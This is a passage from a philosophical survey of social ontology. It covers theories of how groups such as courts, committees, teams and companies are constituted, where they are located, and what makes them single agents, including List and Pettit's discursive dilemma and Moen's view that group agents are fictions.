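The couple formed by John and Mary exists only while they are married. If they divorce, both people and their sum still exist, but the couple does not. Two committees with the same members are distinct because the members stand in different relations in each.

A rigid embodiment cannot gain a part, but a family can gain a child. To allow for this, Fine introduces *variable embodiment*, which forms an object that appears as different rigid embodiments at different times. Suppose John and Mary have a daughter, Sue, and later a son, whom we can call Tom. The family *F* then has these manifestations:

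- before Tom's birth, *F* is manifested as ⟨John, Mary, Sue / *R*₁⟩
- after it, *F* is manifested as ⟨John, Mary, Sue, Tom / *R*₂⟩

Here *R*₁ combines several simpler relations: John is Mary's spouse, and Sue is the child of each of them. *R*₂ adds that Tom is also their child. A principle, roughly "these spouses and whatever children they have", unites the two manifestations by picking out the right one at each time. The family is not identical to either manifestation. Fine also allows a role to have no occupant, as in a family with one parent, or several, as in a family with two fathers. A court can therefore keep its structure while a seat is vacant.

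This handles replacement, growth, coextensive groups and restructuring, but a court whose judges have all resigned is still a difficulty. Strohmaier accepts that a whole must have parts, and uses Fine's theory to argue that such examples do not defeat the parthood view. One possible reply is that groups have parts other than people. Fine counts buildings among them, so a court without judges might still have its courthouse as a part. This reply would not help with a corporation that has no physical parts, which some philosophers think is possible.

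The principle is another weak point in Fine's theory. Fine imagines a department whose rules say that no committee may last more than a year without the department's consent. Once the grievance committee has run for a year, its continued existence depends partly on the department's consenting that *this very committee* continue. The principle that fixes what the committee is therefore mentions the committee. Fine suspects that this circle is harmless, because the principle mentions the committee only as the object of people's thoughts. Arguably a bigger worry is that the theory rules out so little. If any principle will do, there is also an object that is manifested as the Supreme Court on weekdays and as a bridge club at weekends. Fine welcomes an abundance of wholes, so this one need not trouble him, but it means that his theory describes how a group with a known principle persists and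 does not determine which principles belong to real groups.

### The judge's hand

Accounts of groups as sums, structures or embodiments usually treat members as parts, so they all face an objection from the transitivity of parthood.

1. A judge's hand is part of the judge.
2. The judge is part of the court.
3. If *x* is part of *y*, and *y* is part of *z*, then *x* is part of *z*.
4. So the judge's hand is part of the court.

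If being a member is just being a part, it also follows that the hand is a member of the court, which is absurd. The same reasoning applies to groups within groups. In Hawley's example, the Institute of Philosophy in London admits whole university departments as members. Professor Gromit belongs to a department that belongs to the Institute, but under the Institute's rules that does not make him a member.

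Giving up step 3 would be a high price, because most theories of parts rely on it. Hawley instead denies that membership is *just* parthood. Every organ of a dog is part of the dog, but not every part of a dog is an organ, and membership may likewise be parthood plus something else. Write *P*(*x*, *y*) for "*x* is part of *y*" and *C*(*x*, *y*) for whatever the further condition is. Membership is then

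*M*(*x*, *y*) ↔ *P*(*x*, *y*) ∧ *C*(*x*, *y*).

If a hand is part of a judge and the judge is a member of a court, we can infer that the hand is part of the court, but we can't infer that it is a member of the court unless it also meets the further condition for membership.

Strohmaier proposes that the members of a group are exactly those parts that are agents and that someone or something has designated, in an appropriate way, to help the group function. Designation alone is not enough. If Congress passed laws naming stones as members of the Supreme Court, the stones would still not be members. Being an agent is not enough either, since Gromit is an agent but not a member. Nor is having a function in the group, because a hand that holds the door open for the reading group has a kind of function but is not a member.

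This definition excludes hands and stones, and it excludes Gromit unless the Institute's rules designate him. The Court's clerks are a harder case. A clerk is an agent whom the Court appoints to help with its work, so if clerks are parts of the Court, the definition seems to make them members. Strohmaier could deny that they are parts, or say that their appointment is not the appropriate kind of designation. Either way, we have to decide where the Court ends on other grounds before we can apply the definition.

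In her July 2026 talk *Constituted Group Agents*, Berrutti Bartesaghi argues against theories that treat members as parts of group agents, because transitivity is a key feature of parthood and the relation between members and group agents is not transitive. Her main target is Stephanie Collins, who argued in 2023 that organisations are material objects with people as material parts, much as a pizza has slices. Berrutti Bartesaghi extends the objection to Hawley and Tobias Hansson Wahlberg, and to Harris's constitution view, which she thinks also relies on parthood.

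The objection succeeds against anyone who equates membership with parthood. To succeed against Hawley's reply, it also needs the claim that a judge's hand is not even *part* of the court, which is less obvious. Discussing a similar case, Achille Varzi suggests that "the musician's arm is part of the orchestra" sounds false even though it is true, because in ordinary talk "part" often means a part with a function in the whole. Accepting that the hand is part of the court also has milder consequences than it first seems. If the judge slaps someone at home with that hand, the court has not slapped anyone. The judge is part of the court too, and nobody infers that the court does whatever the judge does.

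Berrutti Bartesaghi's alternative, which she develops from Baker's account, is a constitution relation that does not involve parthood. This avoids the objection about hands, because a hand does not occupy the same space as the judge and so does not constitute the judge, which means there is no chain from hand to court. But on Baker's view, the judge's whole body does constitute the judge, and Zimmerman showed that Baker's relation is transitive. Unless Berrutti Bartesaghi changes Baker's definition, a version of the objection will still apply to bodies.

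### Where is the organisation?

If members are parts of a group, the group should be at least partly where they are. Fine credits Ruben with first noticing that this often seems false. All Souls College consists at least partly of its fellows, but if they all go on holiday to Corsica, the college stays in Oxford and no part of it is in Corsica.

Frank Hindriks calls this the location problem and shows that it is no easier to place an organisation at its official address. Suppose a shipping company has its registered office in one city, its managers in another and its crews at sea. The registered office may be little more than a mailbox. It would be odd to say that the company is inside the mailbox or that it moves whenever its crews do, even though it could not exist without people.

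Hindriks proposes that the company is *constituted* by things that are not themselves social. He describes constitution as unity without identity, and a constituted thing can have properties that do not reduce to those of its constituents. A statue can be badly made even though its clay is not, and a company could have a legal address that none of its people has.

A statue and its clay always share a location, though, so location is an awkward property to use here. Baker's definition and Wilson's conditions both require a thing and its constituent to be in the same place. If the company is at the mailbox and its members are not, its members do not constitute it in either sense. Hindriks needs a looser relation, and Fine complains that Hindriks's account does not explain how a group could be composed of its members. Fine thinks Hawley has the opposite problem, since she can explain that but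 has difficulty allowing that a group is often not where its members are.

Fine's own solution is to distinguish *spatial parts* from merely *temporal parts*. A spatial part contributes to where the whole is, while a merely temporal part belongs to the whole at a time without contributing to its location. The college building is a spatial part of All Souls and the fellows are only temporal parts, so the college stays in Oxford even when the fellows travel. A team's players are spatial parts, so if they fly to Corsica, the team is in Corsica. An academic department could be treated either way. The Red Cross may have no spatial parts, and so no location, even though it has members and buildings.

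Fine could be suspected of choosing the label that gives the answer he wants, but he replies in effect that we do this with ordinary objects. A house is red if its exterior is red, a grapefruit is red if its flesh is, and there is no general rule for which part of a thing determines its colour. Fine uses the same idea to explain how France can both be a charter member of the United Nations and have a temperate climate. It has a state and a territory as parts, and each accounts for different properties.

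Berrutti Bartesaghi argues that Hindriks, Epstein and Uzquiano pick the wrong material object because they mistake a group's institutional or legal location for the source of its actions. In her view, agency requires something material because an action has to start somewhere, and a group with its own physical location can be the source of an action in a way that is not just its members' doing. Her distinction between legal location and the source of action is useful even to someone who rejects her theory. A court deciding whether it has jurisdiction over the shipping company needs the registered office, even if it is only a mailbox, but an investigator trying to learn how the company came to dump oil at sea needs to find the people and equipment involved.

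### How social constitution differs

Jansen thinks Baker's definition works well for a banknote but badly for a group. He lists six ways in which social constitution can go beyond it.

| | Baker's material constitution | Social constitution, for Jansen |
|---|---|---|
| Number of constituents | One thing constitutes one thing | Several people can constitute a group |
| Number of things constituted | At most one of a given primary kind | The same people can constitute several groups |
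| Material | Constituents are material | Commitments and obligations can be among the constituents, and companies and electronic money need not be material |
| Place | The two things coincide in space | Companies, contracts and bank accounts may have no location |
| Kinds | Only primary kinds count | Roles such as husband and widow need an explanation too |
| Transitivity | Transitive | Sometimes not transitive, as with bodies, members and a bridge club |

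Baker can account for the number of constituents by treating the members' sum as a single constituent. Her limit on what that sum can constitute is harder to defend. She added it to stop one body from constituting two persons, but Jansen points out that one sheet of paper seems able to constitute two letters, one on each side. The same ink marks might also form different letters in two languages. If outside conventions help to make something a letter, it is not surprising that two conventions can make two letters, or that two sets of rules can make two clubs from the same members.

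Jansen counts commitments and obligations as "external" constituents of a group, while agreeing that they are neither members nor parts of it. Wilson would call them extrinsic conditions and reserve "constituent" for what shares the group's matter. This difference is partly a matter of terminology, since the two could agree on all the facts about a club and still list different constituents.

Jansen also distinguishes several varieties of social constitution. In *trivial* constitution, people make up a sum merely by existing. This would not count as constitution under Wilson's conditions, because the people could not exist without their sum. In *interactional* constitution, what people have done together leaves them with commitments or habits of co-operation that help make them a couple or a circle of friends. *Institutional* constitution is a special case of this in which the group has formal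 rules.

A registered association in German law is an example of the institutional variety. At least seven people must found it and register it with the local court. Jansen argues that the registration does not constitute the association, because it is over by the time the association exists. The papers are only a record. The structure of rights and duties that registration created does last, so it can help to constitute the association from then on. Friends rarely have anything so definite, though Jansen repeats a story that the philosopher Max Horkheimer and the economist Friedrich Pollock drew up a contract for their friendship. More often, a commitment grows out of repeated co-operation and is never stated.

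Jansen gives no general definition of social constitution. He finds it hard to state any conditions that all its varieties meet, except that nothing constitutes itself and no two things constitute each other. But the relation between a thing and its smaller parts also meets both conditions. Once constitution no longer requires shared matter or location, we learn little from the claim that members constitute a group rather than being parts of it, until we specify which people, rules and commitments are involved and what each contributes.

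## Does a group agent depend on its inner organisation or on conditions outside it?

Nine lawyers in a room do not constitute the US Supreme Court, even if each would make a good justice. Philosophers who hold that members constitute a group agent disagree about what the lawyers lack. The lawyers might need to be organised among themselves in a certain way, or something might have to happen outside the group, such as a vote in the Senate, or both.

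On Uzquiano's definition, roughly, people constitute a group at a given time when they are its members at that time, having met whatever conditions the group sets for membership. Epstein, who argues in *The Ant Trap* that the social world is less centred on people than most theorists assume, finds this definition uninformative. It tells us only that nine people make up the Supreme Court because they have met the conditions for making up the Court. Uzquiano could answer that he needed the definition only to allow for changes in a court's justices, and that constitutional lawyers can supply the conditions. But then the definition doesn't help us decide whether those conditions concern the justices' dealings with each other or the world around them.

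### A team before it has players

Epstein's own account starts with the example of a university basketball team. Somebody fills in forms online, and the team then exists with an empty roster. Players join later by signing the roster. Creating the team is therefore a separate event from supplying it with players, and need not involve any players.

The same distinction applies to older institutions. Epstein (2018), in *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks*, distinguishes the fact that the Supreme Court existed on 1 January 2018 from the fact that Alito, Breyer and seven others constituted it on that day. He thinks that much of the literature on social groups conflates such facts. If they are different, one may depend on conditions inside the group and the other on conditions outside it.

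In *What are social groups?*, Epstein (2017) turns this into a method. For any kind of group, he asks when a new one comes to exist, when it continues to exist, which people constitute it at a given moment, and what makes a group in one situation the same group as one in another. His tentative answers to the first three questions differ widely between kinds of group.

| Kind of group | It comes to exist when | It continues while | The people who constitute it |
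|---|---|---|---|
| Street musicians | People start playing together on the street | The playing goes on at that spot without a real break | Those performing together with the relevant shared intentions, in an unbroken line from the first performers |
| Elected faculty committee at Tufts University | The faculty completes the process of voting and setting it up | The college exists and the faculty has not disbanded it | Those who have come through the official rotation of members, in an unbroken line from the start |
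| Capitalist social class | An economy takes on a certain structure, in which this group plays a role | The economy keeps that structure | Everyone who has performed that role within a reasonable period |

A group of street musicians depends mostly on its inner organisation, since its members have to stand close together, join in and respond to each other. A faculty committee needs very little of this. Its members may be at odds for long stretches, but it remains a committee until the faculty disbands it. These examples suggest that some groups depend more on inner organisation and others more on outside conditions, and Epstein thinks theorists have gone wrong by looking for a single answer. He makes a good case about groups in general, which for him may include all middle-income people. But group agents are a much narrower class, and they might still have something in common that other groups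 lack.

His definition of constitution uses the idea of grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, as facts about pixels ground the fact that a screen is showing a red square. For Epstein, *A* constitutes *B* at a time when two conditions hold:

1. *A* coincides with *B* at that time.
2. Certain facts about *A* partly ground the fact that *B* has the material constitution it does at that time.

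The word "partly" allows for outside facts. A player's signature and the league's acceptance of the roster together make her one of the people who constitute the team. On its own, the definition is hardly more informative than Uzquiano's, because it does not specify which facts about *A* matter. Those have to be specified for each kind of group. The first condition also has the same problem with location, since a college may stay in Oxford while its fellows are in Corsica.

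### Grounds and anchors

Epstein divides the outside facts into grounds and anchors. A piece of paper is a dollar bill because the right government bureau printed it, and that fact is a ground. Anchors are the facts that explain why being printed there is the condition for being a dollar bill. In the basketball example, the completed forms are among the grounds for the team's existence, while whatever gave the university's rules their force anchors the conditions the forms have to meet.

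A category can apply at times and places where its anchors are absent. The treaties and trials that settled what makes someone a war criminal date mostly from the twentieth century, but Epstein counts Genghis Khan as a war criminal. He would say the same of Genghis Khan in a possible world that ended in 1500. Some categories apply more narrowly. The 1934 law that defined insider trading was not retroactive, so someone who traded on inside information in 1933 was not an insider trader.

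Katherine Hawley and Mari Mikkola object that anchors could count as further grounds. Epstein replies that only facts in a possible world can ground other facts in that world, so modern treaties cannot ground anything in a world that ends in 1500. He admits that his opponents could revise this rule about grounding, but he thinks doing so would have serious drawbacks.

The dispute affects how we should test for outside conditions. One test separates Wilson's two kinds of constitution by keeping the constituents as they are and imagining different surroundings. If nobody had filled in the forms, there would be no team. If the forms were filled in but the history that gave the rules their force were missing, the answer would depend on whether "team" works more like "war criminal" or like "insider trader". The same uncertainty affects Wilson's prehistoric marble, since someone who thought that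 our concept of a statue applies retroactively, as "war criminal" does, could call it a statue after all. Forms, votes and appointments are therefore better examples of outside conditions than the general existence of a practice.

### Can a court be empty?

If existing and having members are separate matters, a group might exist with no members. Epstein holds that the Supreme Court could persist even if all its justices were dismissed and not replaced until later.

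Costigan supports this with a comparison to the US presidency. He argues that it would be odd to think the office ceased to exist between John F. Kennedy's assassination and Lyndon Johnson's inauguration. Its powers were set aside until Johnson took them up. Costigan also imagines that a baseball team, the Astros, loses all its players. Major League Baseball would probably still recognise thirty teams, and the owners could sell the empty one or vote to abolish it. He answers the objection that only the *franchise* survives by saying that a franchise is an organised group too, and could also lose its managers and owner.

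The presidency could also support the opposite conclusion. A vacant office is still an office, but it is not a president and cannot veto a bill. Similarly, a court without justices may leave seats and powers for others to fill without leaving a group. Harris defends the idea that people constitute a group by exhibiting its structure, which seems to favour this conclusion because an empty court has nobody to exhibit the structure.

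The two sides are closer than they look if we separate the Court's existence from its agency. An empty court's precedents still bind lower courts and its unfinished cases still await a decision, so something of its outlook survives, but it cannot act on any of this. It differs from a patient under anaesthetic, whom we still call an agent, because the patient will wake up with the same brain and carry on, whereas the court has to wait for a president and a Senate to supply people who can decide things. It seems best to say that the Court would still exist as an institution during the vacancy but would not be an agent. Epstein can then be right about what keeps the Court in existence, even if a group agent needs members who exhibit its structure. Similarly, the forms have given the basketball team with an empty roster a place in the league, but nobody can play for it yet.

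### Shares, sessions and jurisdiction

Epstein also thinks that outside facts affect a group even when it has all its members. He argues against theories that explain a group's intentions and actions by its members' attitudes to each other and to the group. His example is a vote by Microsoft's shareholders, which depends on how many shares each person owns as well as on what each wants.

A company with the same shareholders, holding the same views, can reach opposite decisions if its shares are divided differently. Suppose Ann owns 60 of a company's 100 shares, and Ben and Cal own 20 each. Ann opposes a merger that the other two favour, so the vote fails by 60 to 40. If Ann had sold 20 of her shares to Ben the day before, the merger would have passed by 60 to 40.

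A defender of the attitude theories could point out that the shareholders have accepted a procedure that weights votes by holdings. Epstein replies that this concedes the point, because people can agree to let something other than their attitudes decide the outcome, and their attitudes then no longer determine it.

He is right about that, but the example does not show that anything outside the *group* decided the vote. How much each shareholder owns is part of how the shareholders are related to each other and to the company, so a good description of their organisation would include it. A fact can be outside every member's head and still belong to the group's inner organisation. The share register is further removed from that organisation, and the courts that would settle a dispute about it are further removed still.

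The Supreme Court is a better example for Epstein. He says that if we looked only in the justices' heads, we would not find enough integration for a group agent. The Court's schedule of sessions and its jurisdiction are part of how it deliberates and acts as one body, and outside facts help to determine both. Without those facts, the nine justices, who often disagree, would have no shared list of questions to answer and no fixed time to answer them.

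Epstein accepts that a group may get too little structure from outside to be an agent. The thousands of people in a class action lawsuit are a legal entity, but US law treats the suit as something that a law firm does on their behalf, and he doubts that the class is an agent. In his view, how closely members must be integrated depends on how much structure the group gets from outside, so group agency depends mainly on members' mental states in some cases and on outside facts in others. But none of his examples shows that a group agent can do without inner organisation. A court calendar helps nine justices to reach a decision together only if they hear the same cases and combine their votes.

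### Sam's two sports

Harris's main objection to Epstein is that if signing a roster is enough to make some players constitute a new agent, it is hard to see why signing one would not do the same for a single person. Suppose that Sam signs up both to box and to compete in log rolling, a sport in which two people each try to stay on a floating log longer than the other. There would then be three agents, namely Sam, the boxer he constitutes and the log roller he constitutes. Harris takes this as a reason to deny that outside conditions are enough, because they would create new entities far too easily.

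It is more natural to say that Sam has gained two properties. He has become a boxer in the way that a person becomes a spouse or an anvil becomes a doorstop. If he retires, he will lose a property, but no one will cease to exist. It is difficult to explain why the same description does not fit the basketball players, who might merely have gained the property of being on a team.

A difference in when they began to exist does not by itself explain why a team is distinct from its players. One could argue that the boxer did not exist before Sam signed up, whereas Sam did, so by Leibniz's Law the boxer is not Sam. Harris's argument that the Chicago Enforcers were distinct from their players has the same form. If the argument about Sam fails because "the boxer" is just another way of referring to him, then the argument about the team needs further support.

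The way its members come to work together distinguishes the team from Sam. One player brings the ball up the court, another guards the basket, and each adjusts to what the others are doing. Their signatures made them eligible to do this. Sam's new role does not organise separate people, because there is only Sam. The number of people does not explain the difference either, since many people can sign the same petition without forming a new agent.

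Epstein can reply that existence conditions belong to particular kinds of group. The university's rules provide for creating teams, while nothing in boxing provides for creating boxers in addition to the people who box. But this makes the number of entities depend on how someone wrote the rules. A log-rolling league could declare that each entrant is a one-person team that can be sold, suspended or renamed, and it is not obvious that there would then be more agents.

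Company law allows something like this. In many countries, Sam could register one company for his boxing and another for his log rolling, as the sole owner and director of each. The companies would have separate assets and debts, and one could go bankrupt without the other. Harris's objection would be too strong if it implied that the law cannot do this. Epstein's remark about class actions suggests how to limit the objection, since a legal entity need not be something that acts. Registration can create two legal entities even though Sam still makes every plan and decision in both. If he later hires staff who make decisions by an agreed procedure and can outvote him, there is a much better case for a further agent.

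### Why even a statue needs both

Harris applies Wilson's distinction between compositional and ampliative constitution to these cases. He argues that even a statue, the usual example of the ampliative kind, needs the right inner arrangement as well as outside conditions. Someone has to carve a block of marble for it to become *David*. The presence of sculptors, patrons and museums nearby is not enough, and neither are Michelangelo's plans for the block.

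Write *A* for the required arrangement of the constituents, *E* for the required outside conditions and *G* for the existence of the constituted thing, with □ for "necessarily" as before. Harris's position then amounts to this:

- □((*A* and *E*) → *G*)
- not □(*A* → *G*)
- not □(*E* → *G*)

Wilson could accept much of this. His outside conditions for a statue include artistic means, and nobody can have carved a block that remains uncut. A full enough description of the surroundings therefore implies the arrangement, which makes the third line look false. The disagreement over the statue is then partly about whether to count the carving as an outside condition or as part of the arrangement. The disagreement is more substantial for groups. A governor can validly appoint seven people to a commission before any of them has spoken to another, so the outside condition can hold while the seven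 are still unorganised.

A ready-made artwork is a harder example for Harris. In 1917, Marcel Duchamp submitted an ordinary urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*. He only signed it and turned it on its side, so its becoming an artwork seems to have depended almost entirely on outside conditions. Harris could treat the urinal in the same way as Sam and say that an existing object gained the property of being an artwork. That is plausible, and it shows that the role of inner arrangement in his theory is to distinguish making something new from giving a new status to something old.

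Harris applies the result to groups in what he calls the structural-constitution view. On this view, individuals constitute a group of a certain kind because they exhibit the structure characteristic of that kind.

Individual people constitute the group. Its structure is how they are related and does not have to be counted as an extra constituent.

No single structure makes people a group, since a jury and a string quartet are structured differently. Harris can agree with Epstein on this point.

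"In virtue of" means that the structure has to explain why these people constitute the group, not merely accompany the fact that they do. If every organised group happened to have a bank account, having one would still not explain why its members constitute the group.

The structure that matters is the one characteristic of the group's kind, which different people can exhibit at different times. A court can therefore replace a justice, or add a seat if the larger bench still has the structure of a court.

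Some group structures depend on outside conditions because people cannot exhibit them by themselves. Nine actors could rehearse a play about the Supreme Court so thoroughly that they argue, vote and write opinions just as the justices do. They would still not be a court, because nobody appointed them and no lower court has to follow their rulings. Being a justice partly consists in having certain relations to people outside the group.

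The actors also show that being a court is different from being an agent, since they might well be a group agent of another sort, such as a theatre company. Five strangers stranded on an island might share out the work, keep a count of the food and decide by majority vote when to move camp. Even if no law or institution recognised them and nobody else knew they were alive, they would seem to act as a body. They arguably depend on outside conditions indirectly, since they learned to speak and vote elsewhere, and Wilson thinks that a person's beliefs depend partly on their surroundings. But those are conditions for there being such people. Given the people, inner organisation seems to be enough to make them an agent of some kind. Harris's claim that group agents need both inner organisation and outside conditions is more secure for courts, companies and registered teams, which could not be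 the kinds of group they are without outside conditions.

Structure also leaves open which group the members constitute. Epstein describes one group of street musicians who play at 500 Boylston Street on Monday from ten until two, and another who play there during the same hours on Tuesday. Both groups have the structure characteristic of street musicians, so structure does not explain why the people playing at noon on Tuesday constitute the second group and not the first. Epstein answers that they do so because an unbroken line connects them to the start of Tuesday's performance. If the same people play on both days, one might prefer to say that there is a single band, but that is also a claim about history, and a description of who is playing what at noon would not settle it.

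### One board or two?

Coextensive groups, which have exactly the same members at the same time, are the hardest case for a view based on structure. In Massachusetts, for example, the boards of the state's transportation department and the Boston area's transit authority have had the same members. Suppose that the two boards also have the same chair and that both decide by majority vote. If structure means only the offices and voting rules among the members, the boards have the same structure, and the structural-constitution view appears to imply that they are one group.

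Hawley makes that easier to accept by comparing such cases to a politician who holds two offices. The politician does not become two people, so perhaps a single board can do two jobs. The legislature could abolish one board and keep the other, but that does not settle whether there are two boards or one board with two jobs, because a politician can also lose one office and keep the other.

Someone who holds that there are two boards could instead count relations to outside bodies as part of a group's structure. One board is responsible for a state department and the other for a transit authority, and each answers for different money, so there would be two structures and therefore two groups. But Sam also has different relations to a boxing federation and a log-rolling association. If such relations are enough to make separate agents, he would again constitute two extra agents.

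It would help to count an outside relation as structure only when it changes how the members deal with each other. Two boards with the same members may keep separate agendas, minutes and budgets. A member with a conflict of interest may have to sit out a vote on one board but not the other. If the department's board adopts a forecast of passenger numbers, the transit board has not adopted it until it votes, even though all its members have read it. The boards could even reach opposite decisions about a contract between the two bodies. The same people are then organised in two ways, each with its own positions and plans.

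Nothing similar happens to Sam. His two sports affect when he trains and what he eats, but he can use what he learns about balance in the ring when he is on the log, without any vote. The politician's case is less clear. She may have to keep the papers of her two offices apart and sign a letter from one to the other, but she has one set of beliefs to consult when she answers the letter.

This restriction gives sensible results elsewhere. The department faculty that doubles as a bridge club is two groups, because its four members follow different rules and pursue different aims in each. A city council that acquires the power to license taxis, and uses it in the same meetings under the same procedure, is one council with a new power. If it later sets up separate licensing sessions with their own chair, budget and record of decisions, the case for counting two agents will gradually get stronger.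 Organisations often divide gradually, so there need not be a particular date on which one agent becomes two, or an exact number of agents at every point.

Epstein thinks that how two coinciding groups came to exist is often the most important thing for telling them apart. If the Tufts faculty goes through the whole process of setting up a committee twice, there are two committees, even if the same people sit on both. Epstein uses this idea to argue against Ritchie's structuralism, in particular her proposal that two organised groups are identical if they have the same structure, with the same people in the same roles, at every time and in every possible world. He calls this condition too weak for groups such as the Senate, which could not have had different origins.

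This criticism needs qualifying, because if two votes created two committees, Ritchie's criterion already counts them as two. The faculty could have held the first vote and not the second, and then the first committee would have had a structure and members while the second would not have existed. The criterion doesn't explain why one committee could have existed without the other, but Epstein's appeal to origins does.

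Origins do not settle the number of agents as easily as the number of committees. Suppose the two Tufts committees always meet together, work through one agenda and keep one set of minutes. There would still be two committees, because the faculty's votes created two and the faculty could disband either one. But they would make every decision through one deliberation, and neither would hold a position that the other lacked, so they would be only one agent for as long as they worked this way.

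## What makes several parts act as one agent?

Suppose a company run by three directors, Asha, Bruno and Clara, maintains lifts in blocks of flats. It has twenty employees, hires self-employed engineers when they are too busy, and pays an outside firm to audit its accounts once a year. Knowing what constitutes this company would not tell us whether it is one agent, or whether the hired engineers and the auditor belong to that agent. The example of the two Tufts committees that share one agenda and one set of minutes suggests that an agent needs some unity in how it arrives at its views. Philosophers disagree about what sort of unity it needs, and so they draw the company's boundary in different places.

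### A board that contradicts itself

Christian List and Philip Pettit base their theory of group agents on a problem about voting. Suppose the directors have to judge three propositions about one lift:

- *p*: the cable is badly worn.
- *p* → *q*: if the cable is badly worn, the company must close the lift.
- *q*: the company must close the lift.

Nothing else is wrong with the lift, so all three directors agree that the company must close it only if the first two propositions are both true. Moen (2023) uses the same pattern of judgments in *Groups as fictional agents* to explain List and Pettit's argument.

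| | *p* | *p* → *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | True | True | True |
| Bruno | True | False | False |
| Clara | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each director's views are consistent. Bruno thinks the cable is badly worn but can wait until the next service. Clara thinks a badly worn cable would be a reason to close the lift, but that this one is fine. But if the board follows the majority on every proposition, it will hold that the cable is badly worn, that a badly worn cable means closing the lift, and that the lift can stay open. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

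To be consistent, the board has to go against a majority of its members on something. It could use the premise-based procedure, voting on the first two propositions and accepting whatever follows from them. It would then close the lift, although two of the three directors think it should stay open. Or it could use the conclusion-based procedure and vote only on *q*. The lift would stay open, but the board would have to reject *p* or *p* → *q*, each of which has majority support. The two procedures lead to opposite decisions even though the directors' views are the same in both cases.

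A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments while meeting three conditions: it accepts any complete and consistent set of judgments from each member, it gives all members equal weight, and it treats all propositions alike. A rule that meets these conditions can consider only how many directors support a proposition. On this board, two directors support each of *p*, *p* → *q* and *not-q*, so the rule must give all three the same verdict. The group would be inconsistent whether it judged all three true or all three false.

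1. If two supporters are enough, the board accepts all three, which is a contradiction.
2. If two supporters are not enough, the board rejects all three. It then holds that it must close the lift even though both of the grounds for closing it are false, which contradicts what the directors agree on.

Real boards avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. The premise-based procedure does not treat all propositions alike, because it never puts *q* to a vote. A board that always adopts Asha's judgments will be consistent but will not give its members equal weight.

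A group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments even more than in this example. Suppose closing a lift requires three conditions, and each of the three directors doubts a different one. Two directors then accept each condition, so a board that uses the premise-based procedure will close the lift even though all three directors think it should stay open.

List and Pettit conclude that we can't always explain what a group does by attributing its judgments to its members. The group has to correct the combined judgments when they conflict, which List and Pettit think gives it a "surprising degree of autonomy". They think we can't understand a group's behaviour by studying its members one at a time, just as we can't understand a person's behaviour by studying neurons one at a time.

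### Real agents and pretenders

A single vote is weak evidence of agency. Three strangers could fill in the same table about a lift, apply the premise-based procedure and never meet again. The example is more convincing if the board's earlier judgments constrain its later ones. If the board decided in March that a badly worn cable always means closing the lift, and it finds one in June, it has to close that lift or admit that it has changed its policy.

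In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), Pettit emphasises that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments with others, as people can, and are not just fronts for individuals. If members want their group to be as rational as any agent has to be, they must give it an identity and integrity of its own. For Pettit (2023), the bodies that rule societies and represent them internationally are also group agents.

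Two kinds of thing can seem to be group agents without being so. One is a collection that we call an agent only metaphorically, and Pettit accepts the bond market and the electorate as examples. The other is a front. If Asha owned the whole company and the other directors signed whatever she sent them, the company could still make contracts, but its views would just be Asha's. It would be much harder to call the company a front if the board kept a promise to close unsafe lifts even though two of the three directors would rather have kept the customer.

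Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that, for Pettit, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, which looks like a step that only an existing group agent could take. One possible answer is that the individuals can each agree separately to accept the results of a procedure, much as drivers can each decide to keep left. The group then doesn't have to decide anything before it exists.

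List and Pettit's criterion clearly includes the three directors, because the procedure combines their judgments. It probably also includes the employee who measured the cable, since List and Pettit describe members as a group's "eyes and ears". But a hired engineer who measures the next cable and fills in the same form does the same job for the board, so the criterion seems to give no reason to exclude the engineer. The auditor's case is less obvious. Finding inconsistencies in the company's records is close to the work List and Pettit attribute to the group itself, but the auditor only reports that two figures conflict, and the board decides what to do about it. If the board had to adopt whatever the auditor decided, the auditor would have a better claim to be part of the agent than most employees.

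The voting argument also leaves open whether the agent is the company or only its board. In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) argues that even if some groups are moral agents, it makes little sense to count the corporation as one, and that we should therefore not prosecute corporations. List and Pettit could reply that the directors' votes commit the whole company, whose staff then carry out the decision. This reply works only if the staff do carry it out, which depends on how the company is organised and not on how votes are combined.

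### Are group agents useful fictions?

Moen accepts the voting paradox but denies that it shows groups are agents. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit accept this principle too. Moen argues that we can explain what a group does by what its members want and how they respond to its rules, so we do not need to suppose that the group has a mind.

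A member who sets the agenda can control the result. If Bruno sets it and wants the lift to stay open, he can put only *q* to a vote. Members can also vote strategically. Under the premise-based procedure, Bruno could vote against *p* even though he believes it. The board would then reject *p* by two votes to one, and the lift would stay open. Clara could get the same result by voting against *p* → *q*. Moen cites theorems from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, which imply that almost any procedure other than dictatorship is open to such manipulation.

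Moen therefore thinks the outcome depends on what Bruno and Clara care about. Under either procedure, the board will accept all three propositions if each of them cares most about the premise they believe, and reject all three if both care most about keeping the lift open.

But this holds only because Moen gives both of them the same kind of priority. Suppose that Bruno cares most about getting the board to admit that the cable is badly worn, while Clara cares most about keeping the lift open. Under the premise-based procedure, Bruno votes honestly, Clara votes against *p* → *q*, and the lift stays open. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Bruno votes to close the lift, because a board that closes it has to accept *p*, and the lift closes by two votes to one. The procedure therefore changes the outcome, even though the directors' beliefs and priorities are the same under both procedures.

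Moen can reply that a procedure is part of the directors' surroundings and not a mind, which seems right. But an explanation in terms of individuals then has to include the board's rules, who sets its agenda and what each director expects the others to do. These make up much of what realists about group agents mean by the board's organisation.

Moen thinks it can still be useful to talk about group agents as fictions. He takes three kinds of fiction from Pettit's *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), which argues that group agents are none of the three.

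- An *expressive fiction* is a figure of speech. "The company thinks the lift is safe" would be a short way of talking about what certain people think.
- A *pragmatic fiction* treats one or more people's will as the group's, often to give it legitimacy. Pettit attributes this view to Thomas Hobbes, who held that the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all.
- A *theoretical fiction* is a simplified model. Scholars of international relations often model a state as an agent that wants to spend less on defence, without believing that it really is one.

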